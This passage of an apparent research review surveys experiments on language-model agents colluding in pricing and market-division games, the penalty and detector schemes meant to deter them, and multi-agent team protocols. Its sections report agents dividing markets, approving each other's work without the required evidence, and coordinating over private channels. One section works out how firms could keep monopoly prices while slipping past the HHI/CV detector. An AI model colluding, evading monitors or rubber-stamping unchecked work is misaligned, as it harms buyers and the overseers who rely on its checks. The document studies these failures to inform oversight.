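Keppo and colleagues also report that having more sellers weakens collusion. Three patient DeepSeek sellers charged 2.00, four charged 1.63, and five ended at about 1.51 without settling. The competitive price also falls as sellers join. By the same demand formula, it is 1.47 for two sellers and about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Prices were therefore about 46, 23 and 15 per cent above the competitive level. Comparing them with the two-seller price of 1.47 would understate these gaps as 36, 11 and 3 per cent.

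Finally, Keppo and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion. Two patient sellers then charged 1.04, barely more than the cost of production. At that price, each earns about 0.02 per round, compared with 0.22 at the Nash equilibrium. The instruction prevented high prices but cost the sellers about nine tenths of the profit they could have made by competing normally. Two short-sighted sellers priced almost as low without the instruction, so the model may already have been bad at finding the competitive price.

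## Penalties and written prohibitions against market division

An instruction to avoid collusion kept GPT-5-mini's prices down in a market where sellers chose only their prices. Firms can also avoid competing by each focusing on a different product. This is harder to prohibit because a firm may have good reasons to specialise even if it isn't trying to avoid competition.

### Two firms and two goods

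In Cournot competition, named after a nineteenth-century economist, firms choose how much to make, and the total determines the price. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, used a version with two firms and two goods, A and B. If the firms together make Q units of a good, each unit sells for

p = 100 − Q/2

Firm 1 pays 40 to make a unit of A and 50 to make a unit of B. Firm 2 pays 50 for A and 40 for B. Each firm can make at most 100 units per round across both products.

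The competitive benchmark is again the Nash equilibrium. Firm 1's most profitable output of A is 60 − q₂/2 units when firm 2 makes q₂, and firm 2's is 50 − q₁/2 when firm 1 makes q₁. Both conditions hold when firm 1 makes 46.7 units and firm 2 makes 26.7. The same applies to B with the roles reversed, so each firm makes more of its cheap good but also some of the other. If the firms divide the market completely, each has a monopoly on its cheap good and earns most by making 60 units of it.

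The table applies these formulas to the two benchmarks and to the output that Lin and colleagues' firms typically chose.

| | Output per firm (cheap good, other good) | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 |
| Complete division | 60 and 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Typical run | 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 3,613 |

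Complete division earns each firm 356 more per round than competing, but either firm could earn more by breaking the arrangement. If firm 2 keeps to 60 units of B, firm 1 can add 20 units of B to its 60 of A, which raises its profit from 1,800 to 2,000 and reduces firm 2's to 1,200.

### Firms that each took one good

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, two firms using the language model GPT-4o were each given the task of maximising profit. They played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Each saw its own notes and up to 30 earlier rounds, but the two could not communicate. In all ten runs with unequal costs, the firms specialised more than they would at the Nash equilibrium. In eight of those runs, each firm settled on roughly 80 units of its cheaper good and 5 of the other. When both goods cost the same to make, each firm split its output roughly evenly.

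Nobody told the firms to divide the market. However, in a later version with six other models, the prompt included advice that making very little of a product, or none, could be justified if it raised profit, so the result is somewhat less spontaneous than it sounds.

The outcome is a partition like the robots' territories, except that the agents chose it themselves. A designer who owned both firms might have chosen the same division, because at the Nash equilibrium each firm makes 26.7 units at a cost of 50 each that the other could make for 40, which wastes 533 per round in total. Separate territories help the robots' owner by keeping the robots from interfering with each other, but dividing a market can harm buyers, who depend on the firms competing.

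In the typical run, dividing the market didn't harm buyers, because the firms made so much of their chosen goods that the price was about 6 below the competitive benchmark. Lin and colleagues note this overproduction and warn that firms could exploit their position if they explored more. Some did in the later version. A firm using GPT-4.1 noted that its rival had practically left one good and that the price was 70, which is the monopoly price. It also planned to watch for "sudden retaliation" in the other good. A firm using Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered returning to a good it had left, which would have restored some competition.

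### A prohibition and a system of penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared three regimes in this market. In the first, firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, every prompt included a fixed text that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. The text warned that firms' decisions might be monitored, but there was no penalty for ignoring it. In the third, a program monitored the market and imposed penalties.

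They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each playing against a copy of itself and against each of the other two. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under every regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. Their prompt, unlike Lin and colleagues' later one, did not suggest that a firm might stop making a product.

The detector is an ordinary program that applies fixed thresholds to the firms' outputs. It looks for four signs:

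- Firms change their output in the same direction at the same time.
- Firms' outputs of a good stay unusually similar for several rounds.
- One firm dominates a good. The measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, it runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly.
- A firm concentrates on one good. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CV), which for two goods is the difference between a firm's two outputs divided by their sum. It runs from 0 for equal outputs to 1 for a firm that makes only one good.

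A second program imposes the penalties, following a published list of permitted steps and recording each one in a log:

1. A warning costs nothing, but both firms can see it.
2. A fine takes 35 per cent of the firm's profit for the round, and later 75 and then 100 per cent if violations continue. The minimum is 200.
3. A suspension removes the firm from the market for a period such as five rounds.

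Warnings and suspensions expire, and a firm can also earn credits that reduce its fine. Two consecutive rounds of recovery earn one credit, which lowers the fine by one level, and a firm can hold up to three credits. It gets no relief while the HHI is above 0.65. At the Nash equilibrium, the HHI is 0.54, which is below this limit.

This is enforcement rather than regimentation, because the program never rewrites a firm's chosen quantities. Only a suspension makes production impossible.

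### How large a penalty has to be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from dividing the market. In this market, Δπ is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356. A first fine takes 35 per cent of 1,800, or 630, so dividing the market stops being profitable when p reaches 356/630, or about 56 per cent. The threshold falls to 26 per cent at the second level, where the fine is 1,350, and to 20 per cent at the third, where it is 1,800.

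The calculation compares one fine with one round's gain. If the firms divide the market for five rounds before the first fine, each gains about 1,780 and keeps most of it after paying a single fine of 630. Fines therefore have to be larger or repeated to make up for slow detection.

The condition also ignores penalties imposed on competing firms by mistake. Suppose the detector catches firms that divide the market 70 per cent of the time but also penalises competing firms 20 per cent of the time. At the first level, a firm expects to lose 441 if it divides the market and 101 if it competes. The difference of 340 is less than the gain of 356, so dividing the market is still profitable. If competing firms were never penalised, the expected loss of 441 would be enough to deter it.

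### Results

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues placed each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far the HHI and CV exceeded their Nash values.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe (tiers 3 and 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit of both firms | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

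Penalties lowered the average tier in all six configurations, to between 1.53 and 2.07. The written prohibition lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 with two copies of Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini. In the other four configurations, the prohibition changed the average tier by no more than 0.2.

The penalties worked through enforcement as well as threat. In 81 of the 90 runs, at least one firm received a warning or a heavier penalty. Across all runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it refused 244 further requests for suspension because the evidence had not persisted for long enough. Firms earned a credit only 30 times. One GPT-5 Mini firm had paid 3,028 in fines by round 25 and still faced a rate of 100 per cent, while its rival was in good standing.

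### What the penalties cost

Total profit was 13,014 (16 per cent) lower with penalties than without a rule. Part of the difference is fines, and part could be the collusive gain that the penalties were meant to remove. The published totals don't separate the two, but a limit can be set on the collusive gain.

Two firms at the Nash equilibrium earn 2,889 per round between them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't state how many rounds a run lasted, but they reproduce a notice from round 25, so at least one run lasted that long. If all runs were equally long, firms at the Nash equilibrium would have earned at least 72,222 per run. The firms without a rule therefore earned at most 7,607 more than the Nash profit on average. Losing this entire gain would explain at most 58 per cent of the fall in profit, and the remaining 5,407 or more must come from fines, suspensions and output choices that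 earned less than normal competition would have. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms without a rule earned less than the Nash profit on average, so they had no average gain to lose.

The results include neither prices nor buyers' surplus, so how much buyers benefited is unknown. The tiers are a poor substitute because a run can land in tier 4 even when buyers pay less than at the Nash equilibrium. This happens when a firm makes 80 units of one good and 5 of the other, which gives a CV of 0.88, more than three times the Nash value of 0.27. Some of the "severe" runs may have looked like this, and preventing them could have raised prices.

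Regimentation would have its own cost. Suppose a rule forced each firm to make equal amounts of both goods. By the same formulas, competing firms would each make 36.7 units of each good. The price would stay at its Nash equilibrium level of 63.3, so buyers would gain nothing, but each firm would earn 1,344 instead of 1,444 because it would make more of the good that costs it more to produce.

### What the comparison can support

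Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to maximise profit. Their experiment supports this for one text in one market, but it provides little evidence about learned norms. The prohibition was a stated norm that the firms read in their prompts. They had never practised it, and no other agent upheld it. By contrast, the agents that learned norms from sanctions had trained for millions of steps in groups that punished violations.

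The penalty regime differed from the prohibition in more than its fines. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own status and its rival's, along with advice on how to recover, including "Diversify across commodities". The prohibition included no such feedback. It also instructed firms to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit, and maximising profit in this market favours some specialisation. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have shown how much of the improvement came from the fines.

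Another weakness is that the detector uses the same two measures that define success. Firms that were fined for a high HHI or CV had a direct reason to lower them, and could do so while keeping prices high. If each firm made 36 units of its cheap good and 24 of the other, buyers would pay the monopoly price of 70 and each firm would earn 1,560, or 116 more than at the Nash equilibrium. But the HHI would be 0.52 and the CV 0.20, both below their Nash values, so the run would fall into tier 0. The detector's check for similar outputs might catch these firms, depending on its threshold, but the run would still count as a complete success.

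These measures also can't show why a firm specialises. Tran and Yu (2026) demonstrate a way to find out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They force a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, but in a copy of the running market, and compare the rival's response with its behaviour in the original. They trained small language models against different rivals. Some learned to match price cuts, while others learned only to keep their own prices high. Both kinds could earn the same cartel profits when paired with copies of themselves, but only the first kind punished a cut. In the two-good market, an investigator could similarly force one firm to start making its rival's good. If the rival did not retaliate, a fine for collusion would be hard to justify, though buyers might still need protection from high prices.

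Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues adjusted the fines and credits in this same market. They discarded designs that failed to reduce severe division, checked the best ones on a second family of models, and then fixed the rules before the final runs. This reduces the risk that the reported results were due to luck, but it doesn't show that the same thresholds would suit a market with different costs or demand.

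### Penalties under other conditions

The six configurations show that the penalties work for several models, but nobody has tested this system in a different market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave larger groups and firms that can communicate to future work. The available evidence, from other penalties in other settings, is mixed.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 as sellers in a pricing market, with a prompt that emphasised protecting profitability. On a scale from 0 (the Nash price) to 1 (the monopoly price), their prices reached 0.57 without a rule and 0.24 with a written warning. A hidden deduction from profits, which grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, lowered prices to 0.08. The sellers saw only their reduced profits and showed no clear sign of recognising a penalty. The deduction took only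 about 5 per cent of their gross profit in the last 50 rounds. Garra ran each condition only seven times.

Fines had much less effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper in which a small DeepSeek model set prices while another copy acted as a "warden" that decided the fines. The sellers' profit level fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. Telling the sellers to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90, while their profits fell. The model seems to have been confused rather than defiant, and similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4.

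Written prohibitions can work, depending on the model and the task. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing market, an instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5-mini's prices to within 2 per cent of the competitive price when only one seller could see its rival's past prices. But the same model became more specialised under Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' prohibition, possibly because a seller can obey a ban on collusion by lowering its price, whereas a firm with unequal costs has to give up specialising even though it makes sense.

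The closest test of penalties under changed conditions used a different task. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, penalties applied from the start of each run, whereas *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) introduced them after collusion had formed. Two agents checked each other's work on computer code and earned 10 points for each correct verdict. They were allowed to accept work only after seeing its complete log, but the logs were always too long for their 200-character messages. After pairs had learned to accept each other's work anyway, they began to lose 10 points each time they accepted work without seeing the complete log.

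| Episodes in which both agents broke the rule | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect on any model. It only cancelled the reward for correctly accepting good work, so it barely met the deterrence condition. The message had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna, which suggests that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' notices may have mattered as much as their fines.

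Cahyono also removed the reason for breaking the rule. Once complete logs could get through, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, even though there was no penalty. The closest equivalent in the two-good market would be to give both firms the same costs, since GPT-4o firms then split their output roughly evenly, but a regulator can rarely do that.

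## Assigned roles and fixed turn order in teams of language-model agents

Agents on one team divide work to serve whoever set the task, unlike firms that divide a market to serve themselves. Developers of language-model teams often give each agent a role in advance, such as programmer or tester, as a human firm would. Without roles, several agents may do the same part of a job while another part goes undone.

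### Four ways to organise a team

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested whether such teams need assigned roles. The project covered more than 20,000 tasks, eight models and up to 256 agents. Its central comparison involves four protocols, which set who decides what and when:

- Coordinator: one agent reads the task and assigns the others their roles. They then all work at the same time.
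- Sequential: the agents work in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, chooses its own role, and contributes or sits out.
- Broadcast: all agents announce the roles they intend to take, read each other's announcements, and then make their final decisions.
- Shared: every agent decides alone and at the same time. It can look up who did what in earlier tasks but can't see what the others are doing now.

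In the coordinator protocol, a language-model agent assigns the tasks, so how good the roles are depends on its plan. The sequential protocol fixes the turn order but leaves roles open, and the shared protocol comes closest to full autonomy.

A separate model, the judge, gave each solution between 1 and 4 points on four criteria:

quality = (accuracy + completeness + coherence + readiness for use) / 16

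The lowest possible score is therefore 0.25 and the highest is 1. A solution with two 4s and two 3s scores 14/16, or 0.875.

The pilot used eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Half of its score came from long tasks that span several fields, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The other half came from tasks in which parties such as the chief executive and the legal department want incompatible things. A later test used 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, and included only the first kind of task.

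| Protocol | What an agent sees before it contributes | Steps in a row for N agents | Quality, 8 agents | Quality, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | its assigned role | 2 | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | finished work of earlier agents | N | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | the others' intentions | 2 | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | roles from earlier tasks | 1 | 0.503 | not reported |

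### Three comparisons, three costs

In the pilot, teams performed better under both restrictions than with full autonomy, so the capability cost was negative (−0.137 for the coordinator and −0.221 for the fixed order). Teams with a coordinator performed worse than those with a fixed order, a cost of 0.084. With the 16 stronger agents, this cost rose to 0.108, or about 1.7 of the judge's 16 points.

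Teams with a coordinator that assigned roles did better than fully autonomous agents but worse than teams using the sequential protocol, so a developer who made only one of these comparisons could be misled about whether assigning roles helps. The best of the four protocols had neither the most control nor the least, a pattern Dochkina calls the "endogeneity paradox".

The fixed order also outperformed the coordinator with two other models. With 16 agents, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.829 in the fixed order and 0.738 under a coordinator, and GLM-5 scored 0.800 and 0.713. Sixteen Claude agents used their freedom to invent 115 different roles over ten tasks. In one experiment, 60 agents contributed nothing, 38 of them by choice.

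The sequential protocol is slow, however. If every step took one minute, 16 agents would need 16 minutes, while a coordinator and its team would need two. Dochkina suggests dividing the agents into small groups that take turns, with the agents in each group working at the same time and reading what earlier groups produced. Four groups of four would then need four minutes. This version has not been tested.

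### Order or information

Unlike fully autonomous agents, agents in the sequential protocol take turns and can read finished work. Either difference could explain their higher score, but Dochkina attributes it to the information they get from the finished work. The broadcast result fits that explanation, because agents that knew only each other's intentions scored 0.510, barely more than agents that knew nothing about what the others were doing. Ranking warehouse robots likewise helps only because later robots plan around the paths of earlier ones.

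The comparison with the coordinator has the same problem. Agents under a coordinator lose both the freedom to choose a role and the chance to read their colleagues' work. A fairer test of assigned roles would have a coordinator assign them and then let the agents work in sequence. If that team did as well as the sequential team whose agents choose their own roles, the 0.108 loss would come from missing information rather than from assigned roles.

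The scores themselves may also be unreliable. Dochkina generated the tasks artificially, and no human graded the results. A language-model judge may prefer longer answers, which could favour teams whose members add to each other's text. In another experiment, with 32 agents in fixed structures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.689, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971. Dochkina attributes this to rigid structures holding strong models back. But DeepSeek v3.2, also a strong model, scored 0.978 in the same structures.

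The sequential protocol did much worse when the parties to a task had conflicting interests. Claude's score fell from 0.875 to 0.594, and GLM-5's from 0.800 to 0.579. Dochkina doesn't report the coordinator's scores on these tasks with 16 agents, so it is unclear whether the fixed order kept its advantage.

### Free roles and weaker models

In a separate test with eight agents, Dochkina compared roles that agents chose freely with roles fixed in advance. Free roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5 per cent, from 0.574 to 0.594, but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6 per cent, from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that only sufficiently capable models benefit from organising themselves, and that weaker ones need a rigid structure. Consistent with this, Claude agents sat out 8.6 per cent of the time and GLM-5 agents only 0.8 per cent, which may mean that GLM-5 is worse at judging when it has nothing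 to add.

The differences are small, about 0.3 and 0.9 points out of the judge's 16, and Dochkina reports no significance test for them. The conclusion also conflicts with the fixed-order results, in which GLM-5 scored 12 per cent higher with self-chosen roles than under a coordinator, close to Claude's gain of 14 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini gained 13 per cent in the pilot.

The published comparisons fit two explanations. GLM-5 may choose roles well once it can see what other agents have done, or it may coordinate so poorly that almost any alternative to its own role assignments looks good.

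Other research suggests that a designer could assign better roles than a coordinator improvises. *ExRole* (2026) derives roles from records of how a team has worked, and reports better results with them on two question-answering benchmarks than with handwritten roles, random roles or none. Roles may also matter more when agents differ, because one agent may then have a role that another would do better. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) found that teams of different models were up to 44 per cent more accurate when each model had the role it was better at. Swapping the roles of the same two models could cut accuracy by 36 per cent.

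### Removing and replacing agents

Dochkina also disrupted teams of 32 agents by removing a random agent, removing a "hub" agent, or switching a quarter of the agents to a different model. Each time, quality recovered within one round.

These tests did not use the four protocols. Every agent was connected to all the others, so removing a hub was probably much like removing any other agent. A coordinator is a more obvious weak point, but the tests didn't remove one. Dochkina lists a resilience score for each protocol, including 0.829 for the fixed order and 0.774 for the coordinator, but doesn't explain how she calculated the scores.

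A team's output can also recover while a bad habit persists. Cahyono replaced one agent in pairs that had learned to accept each other's work without the required evidence. While the reward for correct verdicts continued, the habit returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna. When both agents were new, it developed in only 2 of 15 runs. Even newcomers running a different model adopted the habit in 69 of 90 runs. Dochkina's quality score might not reveal such a habit, because most of the work that Cahyono's agents accepted could still be correct.

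### Robots that call in helpers

In *Tool-RoCo*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested four levels of autonomy with simulated robot arms. In one task, three robots had to put a cup and a mug on the right coasters. In another, two robots packed groceries. In the third, three robots passed cubes along a row of panels because none could reach the whole row. The table shows how many of the three tasks the two larger models completed.

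| Level | How the robots decide | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | one model directs every robot | 3 | 3 |
| Central control with activation | one model also chooses which robots take part | 3 | 3 |
| Separate agents | each robot has its own model, and all take part | 0 | 0 |
| Self-organised | one robot starts and can call in or release others | 0 | 2 |

On these tasks, central control performed much better than separate agents. The central model saw the whole scene, while each separate agent saw only its own part. Dochkina found that a coordinator does worse than agents that choose for themselves, but in both studies the side with more information did better.

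GPT-5 succeeded two more times when it called in helpers than when all the robots were active from the start, but with only five attempts per task, the difference could be due to chance. Both models are now more than a year old, so the failures of separate agents are weak evidence about current ones.

Calls to activate or release another robot made up only 7.09 per cent of all tool calls, and 96.42 per cent of those were activations. At the self-organised level, no model released any helpers. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models cannot detect when help is no longer needed, so idle robots stay active and waste computation.

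The tasks make that hard to judge because they involve only two or three robots, most or all of which have something to do. A perfect team might call in both colleagues at the start and never release them, which would also give an activation share of 100 per cent. A better test would include robots that were useful only at the beginning. Dochkina's agents had an easier decision, since they only had to withdraw themselves, not dismiss others.

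### Roles in a prompt and roles in the software

A role written in a prompt doesn't stop an agent from doing another agent's job. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) notes that agents often disobey such roles, and that they can specialise without being assigned any. A developer can make roles binding by controlling which files and tools each agent may use, which is regimentation in the sense introduced earlier.

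*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared prompt-only roles with enforced roles on programming tasks. A planner read the full requirements, an executor wrote the code, and a verifier decided whether to approve it. In the prompt-only version, all three had the same tools. In the enforced version, each worked in a separate container, so the executor could not open the full requirements and the verifier could not change the code.

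| | Roles in the prompt only | Enforced roles |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier tried to edit the executor's code | 256 | 72 |
| Executor did planning work | 261 | 416 |

The two versions completed statistically indistinguishable shares of the tasks in 400 valid runs, which also included a third version. Enforcement therefore did not detectably reduce capability, and it greatly reduced one kind of role-breaking. But with enforcement, the executors did more of the planner's work, perhaps because they had to fill gaps in the brief they received.

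Verifiers still checked code poorly when they were prevented from editing it. In a separate set of runs with enforced roles, they approved 49 per cent of the submissions that failed an automatic test. Kim and colleagues found that some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the job was complete. This looks more like carelessness than collusion.

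### Collusion inside a cooperating team

Dochkina scored what teams produced, as did Zhang and colleagues, but neither checked whether some members had worked together against the rest. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for this. The agents share a goal, such as distributing software jobs among engineers, scheduling hospital patients or arranging meetings. The researchers know how each choice affects every agent's reward, so they can calculate what an agent would have earned by choosing differently.

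An agent's regret is the highest reward it could have obtained, given the others' choices, minus the reward it did obtain. For a group of agents suspected of colluding, called a coalition,

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

For example, if two coalition members each fall 1 point short of their best option and the four others each fall 4 points short, the coalition advantage is 3. Nakamura and colleagues also measure overall regret, which is how far the whole team falls short of the best possible result. Finally, a language model reads the agents' messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

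In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents got a private channel in addition to the public one. Their instructions did not suggest that they collude. Across 19 models, the private channel raised the message rating by 0.51 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its confidence interval (−0.52 to 1.19) includes zero. Coalition advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. It increased in 15 when the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward.

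The private channel therefore reliably changed agents' messages but not their actions. Even the messages are ambiguous evidence of collusion. In one that Nakamura and colleagues give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which most managers would welcome. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

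There is some evidence that the private channel affected GPT-4.1-mini's actions. Over 50 pairs of runs, the channel raised the model's coalition advantage by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for the longer test after its advantage had already looked high.

Assigned roles affected what a coalition could achieve. In the hospital, most agents ran a single department, while one, the provisioner, moved scarce supplies between hospitals. When instructed to favour themselves, coalitions that included the provisioner usually gained an advantage, but the team's overall regret stayed about the same as without collusion, so a manager who looked only at total output could miss the provisioner's collusion. Coalitions of departments had less success because they controlled less. Designers should therefore watch most closely the roles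 that control what other agents need.

### Measuring coordination itself

Colosseum requires researchers to specify the team's goal and the suspected coalition. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) instead looks for statistical signs that a group behaves as more than a collection of individuals.

In Riedl's game, ten agents each name a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. To reach the target, they have to react differently to the same feedback. If the target is 500 and all ten say 60, the total is 600. If all of them then drop to 40, the total is 400, and the group can swing back and forth forever. If only five drop to 40, the total is 500.

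Riedl's measures use mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess and t is the round, one measure is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where the sum runs over all agents. A positive S means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions can explain. A second measure looks for synergy between pairs, which is information that two agents provide only together. If the next result depended on whether two guesses differed, for instance, neither guess alone would help to predict it, but the two together would predict it perfectly.

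Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the rules. In the second, they also had personas, with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

- Both measures were above their chance levels in all three conditions. On the first, only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed the usual 5 per cent significance test individually, which is no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups.
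- Personas gave agents more stable differences in behaviour, and the added instruction increased these further.
- Only with the added instruction did the guesses of three agents together help to predict the group's next error.
- The share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between conditions.

Assigning personas is a mild external constraint, and here it changed how agents coordinated without measurably changing how often they succeeded. Neither synergy nor its opposite, overlap between agents' information, predicted success on its own, but groups that had both did better (p = 0.014). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses these results to argue that good team performance is not enough to establish emergence.

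Riedl did not study collusion, and the first measure could miss an obvious form of it. Suppose two sellers always raise or lower their prices together, with equal probability, and each round's prices determine the next round's. The group's behaviour then carries one bit of information about the next round, but each seller's behaviour alone carries the same bit, so S = 1 − 2 = −1. Riedl acknowledges that overlap between agents lowers the score, which is one reason for using several measures. A positive score would also be ambiguous, because either a team that divides its work well or a coalition that cheats the other agents could produce one.

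### Quality and collusion under the same constraint

None of these studies measures both quality and collusion under Dochkina's four protocols. Kim and colleagues come closest for assigned roles. They recorded task success and role-breaking in the same runs, but an agent that takes over another agent's job isn't necessarily colluding.

Nakamura and colleagues measured both regret and unprompted collusion while varying an external limit on which agents could talk to each other. Teams with sparser connections had higher overall regret and were more prone to collusion than teams in which every agent could reach every other. This may be because agents with many contacts can check what they hear. In a related test, agents in well-connected networks were better at rejecting false rumours. Each comparison used only five random starting points.

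They also tested turn order with Kimi K2 agents instructed to collude. When the colluders acted first instead of in random order, their advantage rose slightly and the team's overall regret fell slightly, but neither change was significant. This is weak evidence about fixed orders in general, because agents in Dochkina's sequential protocol can read all earlier work. That access might expose a private deal, but it might also let the first agents steer the later ones.

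Monitoring had a much larger effect on collusion. A language model read the private channel and reported suspicious messages to the whole team. Among GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to collude, this cut coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. Nakamura and colleagues don't report the team's overall regret with and without the monitor, so the monitor's effect on the team's performance is unknown.

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, measured both outcomes, but they tested training rather than an outside limit on the agents. They used a longer version of the game in Cahyono's study and rewarded agents during training for basing their verdicts on evidence. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted work without the required log fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent. The agents solved 86.5 per cent of their own tasks after training, compared with 87.0 per cent before.

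Luo and colleagues also trained a comparison variant that rewarded only the checking, not the agents' own work. After four rounds of training, its task success was 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent for the untrained model, a loss that measuring collusion alone would not have shown. When training also rewarded the agents' own work, task success after four rounds was 86.7 per cent, and collusion was lower too.

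Luo and colleagues also compared ten untrained models in the same game. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5 per cent, but colluded in 82 per cent of episodes. Gemma 4 31B solved 86.0 per cent and colluded in 14 per cent. A developer who chose between them by task success alone would pick the model that colluded almost six times as often.

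## Which tasks can be divided without loss

Roles, turn orders and monitors are only worth using if one agent's work can spoil another's. Otherwise, several agents can work separately and a simple program can combine their results at the end. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) proposes a test for identifying such tasks, borrowed from research on databases spread over many computers.

### Conclusions that later information cannot overturn

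A task is monotonic if new information can add to earlier conclusions but never overturn them. Suppose two agents look for faults in a machine. One lists faults 3 and 8, the other lists 8 and 12, and the merged list is 3, 8 and 12. If a third agent later reports fault 15, the list grows but everything already on it is still correct, and the agents could have reported in any order.

Sharing a budget is not monotonic, because one agent's acceptable choice can become unacceptable when another agent acts. Suppose two agents may spend 100 between them. One commits 60, and the other, unaware of this, commits 50. Each amount is within the limit on its own, but together they come to 110.

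For the formal definition, let H be everything that has happened so far, and H′ any longer history that begins with H. A task is monotonic if, for every such H and H′,

each outcome o allowed after H has an outcome o′ allowed after H′ with o ≤ o′

where o ≤ o′ means that o′ keeps what o established and may add to it. The exact wording of a conclusion can decide the matter. "At least three faults" survives the discovery of a fourth, but "exactly three faults" doesn't.

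According to a theorem from database research, agents can be sure of a correct result without coordination exactly when the task is monotonic. Coordination here means anything that makes agents wait or act in a set order to prevent inconsistent results. Ju extends the theorem to organisations. If each agent in a chain only adds to what it receives, the agents need no coordination beyond getting their inputs in the right order. Feedback is harmless if a later agent only adds comments, but not if it can reject or replace earlier work. By the same test, robots that share a doorway one cell wide need some coordination, because only one robot can use it at a time.

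### Independent agents with a shared limit

Ju tested this with three language models on ten office tasks. Four were monotonic, such as writing marketing copy for four channels, and two only needed their steps done in the right order. Each of the other four had a shared limit: $50 million for five divisions, 25 new positions for five departments, 200 points of effort for a software team's next work period, or 40 hours on each of two production lines.

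In one condition, an orchestrator (a language model that directs the others) assigned the parts, passed on results and reconciled conflicting requests. In the other, each agent saw only the description of its own part, and a program joined the outputs. Ju ran every task ten times per model in each condition.

Without an orchestrator, the agents broke the shared limit in all 120 runs, and a program that added up their figures confirmed every case. Independent agents failed in only one of 120 runs on the monotonic tasks, but on one of the two ordered tasks, two of the models succeeded in only 60 and 70 per cent of runs. The orchestrator prevented many of the failures on the tasks with a shared limit. But across all ten tasks, coordinated runs used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

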